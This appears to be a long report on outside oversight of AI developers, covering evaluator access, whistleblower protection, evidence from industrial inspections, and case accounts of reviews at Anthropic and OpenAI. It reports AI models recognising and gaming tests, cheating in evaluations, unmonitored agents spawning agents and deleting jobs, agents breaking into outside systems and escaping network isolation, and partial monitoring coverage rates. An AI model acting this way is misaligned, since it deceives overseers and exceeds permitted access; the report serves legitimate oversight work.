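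The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers contractors and their staff as well as employees. It protects people who learn of a breach of certain EU laws through their work and report it internally or to a public authority, if they have reasonable grounds to believe the report is true. The AI Act extends this protection to reports of breaches of the Act itself. The directive protects people who go public only in certain cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. An employer that punishes someone after a report has to prove that it had a justified reason.

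None of these laws fits an ordinary conversation with METR well. A researcher might tell METR, for example, that planted misreports may be easier to catch than real ones. An evaluator needs to know this, but it doesn't allege a crime, a breach of the AI Act or a specific danger to the public. METR is also a private organisation with no authority over the researcher. If the company dismissed the researcher for that answer, SB 53 would probably not protect them.

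The same remark might have more protection if the researcher made it to a manager or a federal authority, since both are on SB 53's list. The federal authority could include CAISI, the government's evaluator. But the researcher would still need to believe that the weakness posed a serious danger or broke the law. Most useful answers are about doubts and trade-offs, and people usually can't tell yet whether these amount to a danger.

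Evaluators' own protection has gaps. SB 53 covers a developer's employees, so it wouldn't cover a METR researcher working in the developer's office, but the EU directive might. Charnock and colleagues suggest that agreements should preserve evaluators' whistleblowing rights and commit the developer not to sue them for good-faith work within the agreed scope. Staff who answer evaluators' questions need a similar commitment from their employer.

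A developer in the EU could close part of the gap by asking an outside organisation to run its internal reporting channel, which the directive allows. The directive would protect reports of a breach made through that channel, even though an outsider received them, but it still wouldn't protect everyday answers to an evaluator.

### Terms for staff who answer

The law protects little of the contact between staff and evaluators, so the developer has to protect it by contract and company policy. Each promise below has a drawback for the developer. The time estimates are invented examples for a safety team of 40 and six embedded evaluators.

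The developer should begin by giving every member of the team written permission to talk. Anthropic's comparison with a colleague is a good model, because staff already know what they would tell a colleague. The permission also needs to name the channels they may use, since that was one of the points in dispute at OpenAI. It could read:

> You may tell the named evaluators anything you would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk, in person, in the shared channel or on the evaluators' company accounts. Do not share customer data, legal advice or model architecture. If you are unsure, ask for a ruling. We will not discipline you for an answer you give in good faith under these terms.

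This arrangement gives the company less control over what evaluators learn. Some employees will misjudge what they could tell a colleague and reveal a secret to an evaluator, and the company will have promised not to punish honest mistakes. It can limit the damage by holding evaluators to the same confidentiality terms as employees, so that they may not pass the secret on.

The three OpenAI researchers worried that new designs could make a model's reasoning harder to read. An evaluator can hardly assess that risk if the ban on sharing architecture stops staff from mentioning design at all. The permission could let staff describe the effect of a design without explaining how it works. For example, a researcher could say that a new model writes down half as much of its reasoning as the last one.

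Staff will still meet doubtful cases, and they need quick answers. A lawyer and a senior researcher could rule on each question within one working day and record the decision in a log that the evaluators can read. The researcher is needed because a lawyer working alone has little reason to say yes. If each evaluator's work raises two doubtful questions a week, and each ruling takes both people half an hour, the total is 12 hours a week. When the answer is no, the company should give its reason, and the evaluator should be free to report the refusal and the kind of information withheld.

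A named liaison can find documents, arrange access and pass on questions. Korbak's experience suggests that the job is risky for the liaison, who talks to evaluators most often and so has the most chances to say something the company later regrets. Two people should therefore share it. One can handle technical questions while the other, from the security team, records what the company has approved. During an incident this might take half of each person's time. Evaluators should also be able to reach staff without going through either liaison, or the company could control the assessment by controlling the liaisons.

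Some interviews with staff have to be private. In October, METR proposed that developers let evaluators speak to staff alone, NDTV reported. A company that sends an observer or reads the interview notes to protect its secrets will also learn who criticised the head of safety. It can instead check the draft report for secrets, after the evaluators have removed anything that would identify a source.

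Interviewing everyone also helps, because nobody then stands out for having been interviewed. One hour with each of 40 people every quarter, plus an hour for each to prepare, comes to 320 hours a year, less than half a percent of the team's time. The bigger drawback is that the company won't know exactly what its staff have said, and may first hear of a complaint when it reads the draft.

Outside review of discipline is the most expensive term and probably the most important. A company that wants to dismiss or demote someone who has dealt with an evaluator in the past year should first give that person a written reason. An independent employment lawyer, whom the board committee and the evaluator choose together, would then see the evidence in confidence. The lawyer would decide whether the contact fell within the written permission, whether the company had treated similar breaches the same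 way, and whether it would have taken the same step if the person had never spoken to an evaluator.

The company could suspend the person's access on the first day, so a real leaker couldn't do further harm. It would have to pay the reviewer's fee and perhaps three more weeks of salary, and it might have to keep an employee whom its managers no longer trust. But if the reviewer upheld a dismissal, the company could say so without revealing any secrets, and the remaining staff would have more reason to believe the dismissal was justified than if they had only the company's word.

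A review of this kind in October might have established whether Korbak's messages were part of his job and whether OpenAI's objections to them justified dismissal. The review would have been harder without a written permission to compare the messages with, so a developer should have both the permission and the review process in place before the first evaluator arrives. It can then check whether staff believe the promise by adding a statement to its staff survey, such as "I could answer this evaluator honestly without harming my career".

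## Checking whether oversight changes behaviour: evidence from other industries

An AI developer that has had evaluators on site for a year may not be able to tell from its safety team's own records whether the team now works differently. A longer incident log may mean that the models have become more dangerous or that staff are writing down things they used to ignore, while a shorter one may mean that staff are more careful or are reporting less. Staff may also return to their old habits once the evaluators leave.

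Researchers who study workplace safety have struggled for decades to distinguish changes in safety from changes in reporting. American employers must keep a log of injuries, and inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) often find it incomplete and order the employer to keep it properly. The employer then records more injuries, even if the workplace is no more dangerous. The economist David Levine gave an extreme example in testimony to Congress, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). In the late 1980s, OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

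### Why simple comparisons mislead

Comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones doesn't show whether inspections improve safety, because inspectors often go where there has just been an accident or a complaint. Inspected workplaces therefore tend to have more injuries, but the inspections didn't cause them.

Comparing the same workplace before and after an inspection can also mislead, because an unusually bad year may have prompted the inspection. Suppose a factory that usually has about 10 injuries a year has 18 one year, is inspected because of it, and has 10 the next year. Injuries have fallen by 44%, but they would probably have fallen just as much without the inspection. OpenAI invited METR in after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, so a quieter six months afterwards would be weak evidence that METR's visit helped.

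Random assignment solves both problems. If inspectors choose workplaces by lottery, the inspected and uninspected workplaces will on average be alike, even in ways nobody thought to measure. Any later difference too large to be chance must then come from the inspections. A lottery doesn't correct bad records, though, so researchers still need a measure of injuries that inspections don't distort.

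### Workplace inspections chosen by lottery

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Writing in *Science*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 firms the agency had picked with 409 similar firms it hadn't. They counted injuries using workers' compensation claims rather than employers' logs, because an inspection doesn't change anyone's reasons for recording a claim.

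Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The improvement seems to have lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no sign that inspections cost jobs or sales, although the estimate for sales was compatible with anything from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise.

The study is slightly weaker than a randomised trial. The researchers knew which firms the lottery had picked but not which others had been in it, so they chose comparison firms by matching industry, region and number of employees. Inspectors could also skip some of the picked firms. In its review, the US Department of Labor therefore rates the study's evidence of cause and effect as "moderate".

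The same three researchers then studied 13,251 workplaces in a federal OSHA programme that used a proper lottery to choose which to inspect between 2001 and 2010. These workplaces had two to four times the average American injury rate. This time the researchers registered their main analysis in advance. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that workplaces picked by the lottery had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, counting the year of the inspection and the next three. A difference that large would arise by chance alone about 7% of the time, so Arnold Ventures, which helped pay for the study, calls the result highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence.

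The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger effect, with each inspection leading to 9% fewer serious injuries over five years. Part of the gap arises because the lottery didn't fully control who was inspected. OSHA inspected about 80% of the workplaces it had drawn, but also 24% of the others within the next three years. The 3% figure compares all the workplaces the lottery picked with all those it didn't, so it understates the effect of an actual inspection. Dividing it by the 56-point difference in inspection rates gives roughly 5%, but this correction is crude because the two groups were inspected at different times. The longer follow-up and other choices in the analysis presumably explain the rest. Both figures are defensible, but they suggest very different effects of inspection.

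The effects behind these averages also vary widely between workplaces. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) estimates that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries on the same budget by inspecting the workplaces where a visit was likely to help most. Johnson's summary of his dissertation, *Three Essays on Nonwage Compensation* (2017), reports that inspecting the workplaces most likely to break the rules would have prevented only slightly more injuries than OSHA's existing method. An auditor that targets the developer with the most compliance failures may therefore miss the one where an audit would prevent the most harm.

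### More inspections or better-chosen ones

More inspections do not necessarily increase compliance much. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a second experiment by the team that tested auditors' pay in Gujarat. An Indian environmental regulator doubled its inspection rate at some plants, and the researchers required it to choose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

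The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator chose itself. The regulator normally concentrated on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which might get ten inspections a year while half of all plants got fewer than one. Duflo and colleagues modelled these choices mathematically and estimated that an inspection the regulator had assigned cut pollution three times as much as a random one. That estimate depends on the model as well as the experiment. They also found that the regulator knew rather little about how much each plant polluted.

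Random visits are the best way to measure the effect of oversight, but they waste some of the evaluators' time on decisions that were never in doubt. The sensible compromise is to let evaluators choose most of what they examine and pick the rest at random.

### What changes while inspectors are in the building

Those studies counted injuries or pollution over months and years. Hospital inspections let researchers compare the week when inspectors are present with the weeks before and after. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, sends teams without warning every 18 to 36 months. A bad inspection can lead to penalties or loss of accreditation.

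*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) used data from 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012 to compare Medicare patients admitted during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before or after. Within 30 days, 7.03% of the patients admitted during inspection weeks had died, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. Adjusting for differences between patients reduced the gap to 0.12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.22. Across the 244,787 admissions in inspection weeks, that comes to about 290 fewer deaths, although the true number could be from about 25 to 540.

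The inspection weeks weren't randomly assigned, but the hospitals didn't choose them either, and the patients in the two groups were much alike. The researchers also shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times. The fall in deaths was larger with the real dates than with 99.5% of the shuffled ones. Major teaching hospitals had a bigger fall, of 0.38 percentage points.

The improvement faded soon after the inspectors left, according to Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, a summary from Harvard Medical School. It also didn't seem to come from the things inspectors check. For example, infection rates did not change in a way that would suggest staff were washing their hands more. The researchers suspect that staff were simply more alert, but they can't say what anyone did differently.

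If safety teams behave like hospital staff, they will be more careful while evaluators are present and less careful once they leave. That would be a reason to keep evaluators there all the time rather than have them visit once a year. But hospital inspectors stay for only about a week, so the study can't show whether the extra care would last through months of sharing an office with evaluators.

Research on accreditation as a whole is more favourable but less reliable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 24 studies that looked at patients' health. Fifteen reported a benefit, five reported no benefit, and none concluded that accreditation did harm overall. Some of these studies compared hospitals with high and low compliance, but a well-run hospital will probably both comply better and treat patients better, whether or not accreditation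 improved either.

### Publicity about one employer's failures

An evaluator without legal powers can still publish its findings, and there is good evidence from OSHA that publicity can change behaviour well beyond the company concerned. In 2009 OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. OSHA didn't announce the cut-off, so employers had no reason to stay just below it.

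In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) treated employers just above and just below the cut-off as if they had been assigned at random. An employer with $41,000 in penalties is probably much like one with $39,000, but more likely to appear in the local newspaper. Johnson compared what OSHA later found at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 km of employers in each group.

The calculation appears in his 2017 working paper. Regional offices didn't always follow the rule, so crossing the cut-off raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Later inspections near employers just above the cut-off found 0.45 fewer violations on average than those near employers just below. If press releases caused the whole difference, each one would have reduced violations by 0.45 ÷ 0.26, or about 1.7 per inspection. Workplaces near employers just below the cut-off averaged 2.36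 violations, so this would be a 73% reduction.

The effect lasted for at least three years, and serious accidents fell as well. Workplaces in other sectors didn't change. Johnson estimated in the working paper that OSHA would need at least 40 inspections to match the effect of one press release, then raised this to 210 in the published paper. The estimate grew fivefold between drafts, so it clearly depends heavily on assumptions, and the 73% figure is safer to quote.

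Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA before the policy began, doubts that its effect lasts, but the data show it lasting for three years. He also told Safety+Health, in *'Regulation by Shaming'*, that the policy misses an employer with a hundred smaller violations, because no single penalty is big enough for a press release. Evaluators risk a similar omission if they publish one dramatic finding about a model and leave out a long list of smaller faults.

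*Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary, notes that publicity worked only where trade unions were strong. Johnson concludes that employers worried less about OSHA than about what their own workers would do with the news. AI safety researchers mostly lack unions, but they are hard to replace, and more than 1,000 employees of AI developers signed "Pacing the Frontier". A critical report might therefore change a developer's behaviour through pressure from its staff, although nobody has tested this.

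### Feedback to the people who do the work

Evaluators can also give staff private feedback on their work. Medicine, where this is called audit and feedback, has tested it more thoroughly than any other field. Someone measures a clinician's work against a standard and gives the clinician the result. The latest review, Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* (2026), covers 292 randomised trials published up to June 2020.

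In the 177 trials that allowed the main comparison, feedback raised the share of cases in which clinicians followed recommended practice by an average of 6.2 percentage points. For example, doctors who had been prescribing the right drug to 60 patients in 100 would prescribe it to about 66. A minority of large improvements evidently pulled up the average, since the median improvement was only 2.7 points and about a quarter of the results showed no improvement.

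Gains were larger when clinicians saw their own results and not just their team's, when they were compared with the best performers, and when the feedback included a plan for improvement. Involving a respected colleague also helped. Comparing clinicians with the average of their peers made no clear difference. To the reviewers' surprise, trials that repeated the feedback had smaller effects than those that didn't. These patterns come mostly from comparing different trials, so other differences between the trials could explain them.

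Evaluators usually produce a long report on a whole company, which is nearly the opposite of what works best in medicine. They could also spend an hour with each researcher whose judgement they examined, discussing what the best teams elsewhere do and one or two things to try next time. The researcher's manager shouldn't receive the individual results, or staff will soon start trying to make their scores look good.

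### When companies promise to police themselves

The White House accord relies on promises without penalties, as the American chemical industry once did. In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later, the industry's trade association set up Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow common codes on safety and pollution. For its first decade or more, the programme had no explicit sanctions for members that broke those promises.

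Andrew King and Michael Lenox published the best-known test of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, in 2000, using the toxic emissions that plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They found no evidence that joining helped companies improve faster, and members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox thought companies were benefiting from the programme's reputation without doing the work. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later studied a longer period and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Membership was not randomly assigned in either study, but they offer little support for voluntary codes on their own.

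Voluntary schemes can also look successful when they achieve nothing. In his testimony, Levine gave the example of OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, whose members have far fewer injuries than their industries' average but need below-average injury rates to join and to stay in. Suppose 100 ordinary firms adopt the programmes' methods, and the methods are useless. Two years later, some firms will have had fewer injuries through luck, and only those can become members. The members will look very safe, and their injury records will have improved. The same thing would happen if AI developers invited outside reviewers mainly after a good year.

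In a 2010 paper, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. They found that plants were more likely to keep this commitment if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. Plants were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without being explicitly threatened. Those with a poor compliance record were the least likely to follow through. The White House accord is also a voluntary commitment, but no agency monitors whether companies keep it.

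### The Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The closest parallel to an AI developer's safety team is a group of Boeing employees who act for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA can't check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's staff to decide whether designs and finished planes meet its rules. Boeing pays these employees and sets their workload, but they are supposed to decide as the regulator would. That gives them a formal duty to an outsider, which most AI safety staff don't have.

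Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The US House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when this software activated unexpectedly in a simulator, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. Boeing employees who were authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but didn't tell the agency.

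Boeing had already surveyed these employees about pressure in November 2016, while the FAA was still certifying the 737 MAX. Of those who replied, 39% said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey can't show that pressure caused any particular bad decision, but Boeing had the results nearly two years before the first crash, and the public saw them only after it.

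Boeing's engineers also had too little contact with the FAA. Under an older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt with it directly. Boeing's engineers later worked in a unit that the company managed, and they dealt with the FAA through the unit's managers. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities reported signs of undue pressure on engineers in the unit and recommended that they be able to talk to FAA engineers without fear of punishment.

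A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the people in these units and assign them an adviser from its own staff. Manufacturers may not stop unit members from contacting the agency, and supervisors who interfere with their work can be fined.

The pressure continued after the reform. When FAA officials interviewed 32 members of Boeing's unit in 2021, about a third raised concerns about their independence. In February 2024, after more than 250 interviews, an expert panel requested by Congress found that Boeing had reorganised the unit in a way that gave managers fewer chances to retaliate, but that they could still do so through pay and the order of layoffs. Some employees doubted that the company's reporting system would protect them. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for a period that began almost three years after the reform. It alleged,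 among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the unit to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on schedule, even though the member had already decided that the plane didn't meet the standards.

These reviews don't measure how much the reforms helped, because every manufacturer came under the new law at once and pressure became easier to report. A better test might come from an arrangement that began in late September 2025, in which the FAA let Boeing's staff issue the final safety certificates for some new planes in alternate weeks, while FAA inspectors issued them in the other weeks. Someone with access to data on the defects that airlines later found could compare the two sets of weeks, as long as Boeing hadn't scheduled its easier planes for one set.

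Boeing's experience suggests that AI developers' safety teams need the right to talk to outsiders, but that this right alone is not enough. If the executive who wants to launch a model also decides the safety team's bonuses, staff know that raising concerns could reduce their pay, even if company policy allows it.

### Gaming and the comfort of an audit

Staff under scrutiny can also learn to pass the test while neglecting what it was meant to measure. Volkswagen did this deliberately. American regulators tested new cars' exhaust in a laboratory using a fixed driving routine, and Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected the routine and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

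Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their official emissions tests for years. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to test several diesel cars on the road, and found that two Volkswagens polluted far more than they should have. In September 2015, the company admitted using software that detected official tests and lowered emissions during them. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have caught this. AI evaluators face a further difficulty, because a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test, even if nobody at the company intended that.

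Box-ticking is usually more innocent. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting professor Michael Power described how audits turn into box-ticking, or what he called "rituals of verification". Auditors often can't judge the work itself, so they examine the organisation's systems for controlling the work. Organisations respond by building systems that are easy to audit, with written policies, signatures and minutes of meetings. The auditor finds these in order and everyone feels reassured, although nobody has checked whether the work is any good.

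An auditor at an AI developer might confirm that every release had a signed risk assessment without asking whether any assessment had ever changed a release. Power's argument explains how audits can fail but not how often they do, and inspectors in California evidently achieved more than reassurance. The argument still suggests asking, after any review, what the company did differently because of it. A review may change nothing because the team prepared well and left little to correct. If ten reviews in a row change nothing, someone should check a few of the decisions from scratch.

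### A test for an AI developer

A developer could test its own oversight at modest cost. The federal OSHA trial was expected to cost only about $153,000, according to AISP's *A Low-Cost RCT of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* (2014), because it used an existing lottery and records that the government already kept. The design below borrows from that trial and the hospital study, but its numbers are invented.

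Suppose a safety team makes 60 recorded judgements a year about whether test results are good enough. When testing begins for each judgement, a university group randomly decides, with even odds, whether to tell the staff responsible that an outside evaluator will question them. Evaluators may still look into any other judgement that worries them, but the analysis keeps each judgement in its randomly assigned group. Otherwise the most worrying cases would all end up in the questioned group and make the questioning look harmful.

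The group should choose one main measure before the test starts and publish it with the planned calculation. The two OSHA figures of 3% and 9% show how much room the group would otherwise have to choose afterwards. A good measure would be the share of judgements with a serious flaw. Outside reviewers could look for these flaws in the raw test results without knowing which judgements an evaluator had questioned.

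Some of the evidence has to come from records that the safety team can't edit, such as automatic logs of what models did, the security department's files, customer complaints, and the results of tests that an outsider repeats. Comparing these with the team's own incident log helps to show whether conduct has improved or only the paperwork has.

| Team's own incident log | Records outside its control | Most likely explanation |
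|---|---|---|
| More incidents | No change | Staff report more of what happens |
| Fewer incidents | No change | Staff report less of what happens |
| Fewer incidents | Fewer incidents | Staff work more safely, or the models are easier to control |
| Fewer only during visits | Fewer only during visits | Staff take more care while someone is watching |

To find out about the last row, the developer should let the university group choose the weeks of some visits at random and compare them with the weeks on either side. It should also repeat the measurements six and twelve months after the evaluators leave. The OSHA researchers planned to follow workplaces for up to four years, but an AI developer will have replaced its models, and perhaps much of its team, long before then.

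The main weakness is the small number of cases. Suppose reviewers find serious flaws in 12 of the 30 judgements that nobody questioned (40%) and in 6 of the 30 that an evaluator questioned (20%). The 95% margin of error on that 20-point difference is about 23 points, so the difference could still be due to chance. The developer would need about 80 judgements in each group, or nearly three years' worth, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large.

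Smaller effects would be impractical to detect. If oversight reduced incidents by 9%, as inspections reduced injuries in California, a developer would need to see about 1,700 incidents without oversight, and then do a similar amount of work with it, to have the same chance of detecting the change. Hopefully no developer will ever have that many serious incidents, so the only practical measures are frequent, minor problems such as flawed judgements or late documentation. These may be weak evidence about catastrophes.

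The same people will work on both kinds of judgement. If being questioned about one judgement makes a researcher more careful with the next, comparing the two groups will understate the effect of oversight. The lottery could instead decide the order in which whole teams begin their reviews. Four teams can start in 24 different orders, so if oversight had no effect, the lottery would have about a 4% chance of picking the order that best fits the results.

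The six companies that signed the accord could run a joint test, though six is still a tiny sample. If a lottery picked three of them for early review, there would be 20 possible groups, so the three reviewed companies would do better than all the others one time in 20 by luck alone. Starting the reviews one company at a time, in random order, allows 720 possible orders and lets researchers compare each company with its own past. But the companies watch one another closely. If a critical report on one of them makes the rest more careful, as OSHA's press releases did for neighbouring employers, the comparison will understate the effect of oversight.

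## What AI developers have changed after outside reviews

No AI developer is known to have run a randomised test of its own oversight, so the evidence consists of individual cases. The public record often shows what an outsider found and how the developer replied. It less often shows what the developer then changed, and it seldom shows whether anyone outside the developer checked those changes.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

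Anthropic publishes reports on the risk that its models will commit sabotage, meaning harmful acts they take on their own initiative that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR first assessed one of these reports in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In February 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists eight significant issues and 15 minor ones. METR agreed that the sabotage risk was "very low but not negligible". Its main objection was that Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's alignment tests and behave better in them. METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 of METR's own test runs and the previous model in five, though it hadn't checked the two models in the same way.

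METR sent Anthropic its comments on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR then withdrew two of the significant issues and six of the minor ones, mostly because Anthropic had argued its case more fully. Resolving most of the six remaining significant issues would have required new experiments, but one would have required only an added sentence. Anthropic's 2025 report had made its conclusion conditional on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale. METR asked Anthropic to restore that condition and still listed its absence as an issue after the revision.

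The objection about tests also remained after the review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR during the review, partly in a shared Slack channel. Some answers persuaded METR to drop an objection. METR learned from another answer that an experiment on covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments had unnoticed faults. Anthropic evidently had to explain its work in detail, but the exchange doesn't show whether the staff who ran the experiments had expected such questions or would have worked differently if they had.

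METR's second review that spring concerned the risk that a model could automate research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey asking 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five initially gave answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

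The lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50%", so all 16 could have thought the chance was 40% without the survey showing it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) recommends adding an option for less than 1%, surveying more people and using more neutral wording. METR wrote this version of the review assuming that Anthropic would correct its statement about the missing answer.

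METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion in both reviews, but partly because people had already used the model for weeks or months without a major incident. It called the evidence in the second report inadequate by itself. Neither review could have delayed the model's release.

METR had less information when it reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on Anthropic's internal report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic was checking the review.

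METR had much more access for the section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research since the February report. Safety staff should be able to explain why they revised the threshold and why they thought the models were still below it.

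### Monitoring inside Anthropic

METR also recommended in February that Anthropic monitor nearly all use of its coding agent, Claude Code, instead of 10%. By August the coverage was wider but uneven, according to a security commentator's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One monitor checked all output from common agent software when the model used extended reasoning. Another, which also received the model's instructions, checked 25% of the most consequential actions by coding agents and 0.2% of most other internal traffic involving tools. The February and August figures don't measure the same thing, and Anthropic may have planned the expansion anyway, so METR's advice explains at most part of the increase.

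Another recommendation was to attack the monitoring deliberately to find its weaknesses. A METR researcher did this at Anthropic for three weeks during the embedded assessment of early 2026. METR (2026) reported in March that the researcher had found several new weaknesses and Anthropic had since patched some of them. None of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in the sabotage report. The exercise also produced records of covert attacks and a small test set, which could help Anthropic check later versions of its monitors.

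Five months later, Anthropic still described only some of the weaknesses as patched. It left details of the monitoring gaps out of the public report to keep them out of search engines and training data. That reason is sensible, but readers can't tell which gaps remain. METR should be able to check, because it has had employee-level access since October.

An accident at Anthropic showed why monitoring coverage matters. An employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of this from the deletions rather than from its monitors. With no record to examine, it couldn't confirm its belief that the agent had made an honest mistake. It now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks.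 The accident seems more likely than METR's assessment to have prompted that change.

### Tests by government institutes

In 2025, government testers at CAISI reported two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute gave OpenAI more than a dozen reports that year on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. One discovery by government testers also led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards to address a whole class of weakness.

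OpenAI and Anthropic published these accounts themselves. A company has less reason to publicise a fault it decided not to fix, so these accounts can't show what proportion of findings developers act on.

In July 2026, the UK institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, with the models' normal safeguards removed and internet access deliberately allowed. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real targets. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and an OpenAI model took the other two.

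In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", mainly because of this outside test, although it had not yet read the transcripts. It acknowledged that its own arguments probably still supported the lower rating.

At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes made over the previous month. It's hard to tell what the UK finding achieved alone, because the changes also responded to three incidents that Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during other tests. Anthropic blamed the incidents on poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had also sent Congress a letter, which it later walked back, attributing incidents of this kind to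 a misconfiguration and not to misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, discusses a list of criticisms that includes the letter.

Mythos 5.2 did far better than Mythos 5 in later sandbox tests, which suggests that the model's behaviour changed, but Anthropic ran those tests itself. The company planned to have METR independently review the incidents.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

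On 20 July, OpenAI started containing the agents that had broken into Hugging Face, before METR and Redwood Research arrived at the end of the month. Much of what followed would probably have happened without them. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that METR and Redwood's work had informed its analysis of the agents' behaviour, and that advisers including the security company CrowdStrike had helped to validate key findings. The investigators' clearest effect was that OpenAI gave them more data after they questioned what they had.

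The technical report, from August, also contains a plan to prevent a repeat. Its measures were at different stages:

| Stage in August | Measures |
|---|---|
| In force | High-risk code written by models must run in isolated virtual machines; the most severe alerts reach staff at any hour |
| Under way | Removing outside network access from research clusters; monitoring the written reasoning of every model connected to tools; building a company-wide way to halt evaluations |
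| Promised | A protocol saying which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who may stop the work |

Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI says the monitoring it had deployed by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An outsider could check this by running the monitor on the saved records, mixed with harmless ones to measure how often it raises false alarms. METR's investigation did not include that check because its terms excluded OpenAI's plans for fixing the problems.

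The terms also left out the human decisions before the breach. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert about a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI took a compromised system offline on 5 July, made some fixes and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the next day, but OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity until 19 July. It now accepts that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. An evaluator would want to ask the people on duty on 27 June what they knew and what would have persuaded them to stop the run.

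The plan was soon tested when, on 20 September, a research model in training got past the network isolation through a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Containment had failed again, but the company responded much faster than in July.

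By November, OpenAI had a central system that could stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, which fulfils part of the August plan. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The 35-second figure is OpenAI's own, but an outside evaluator could test it by choosing a job at random and timing the stop.

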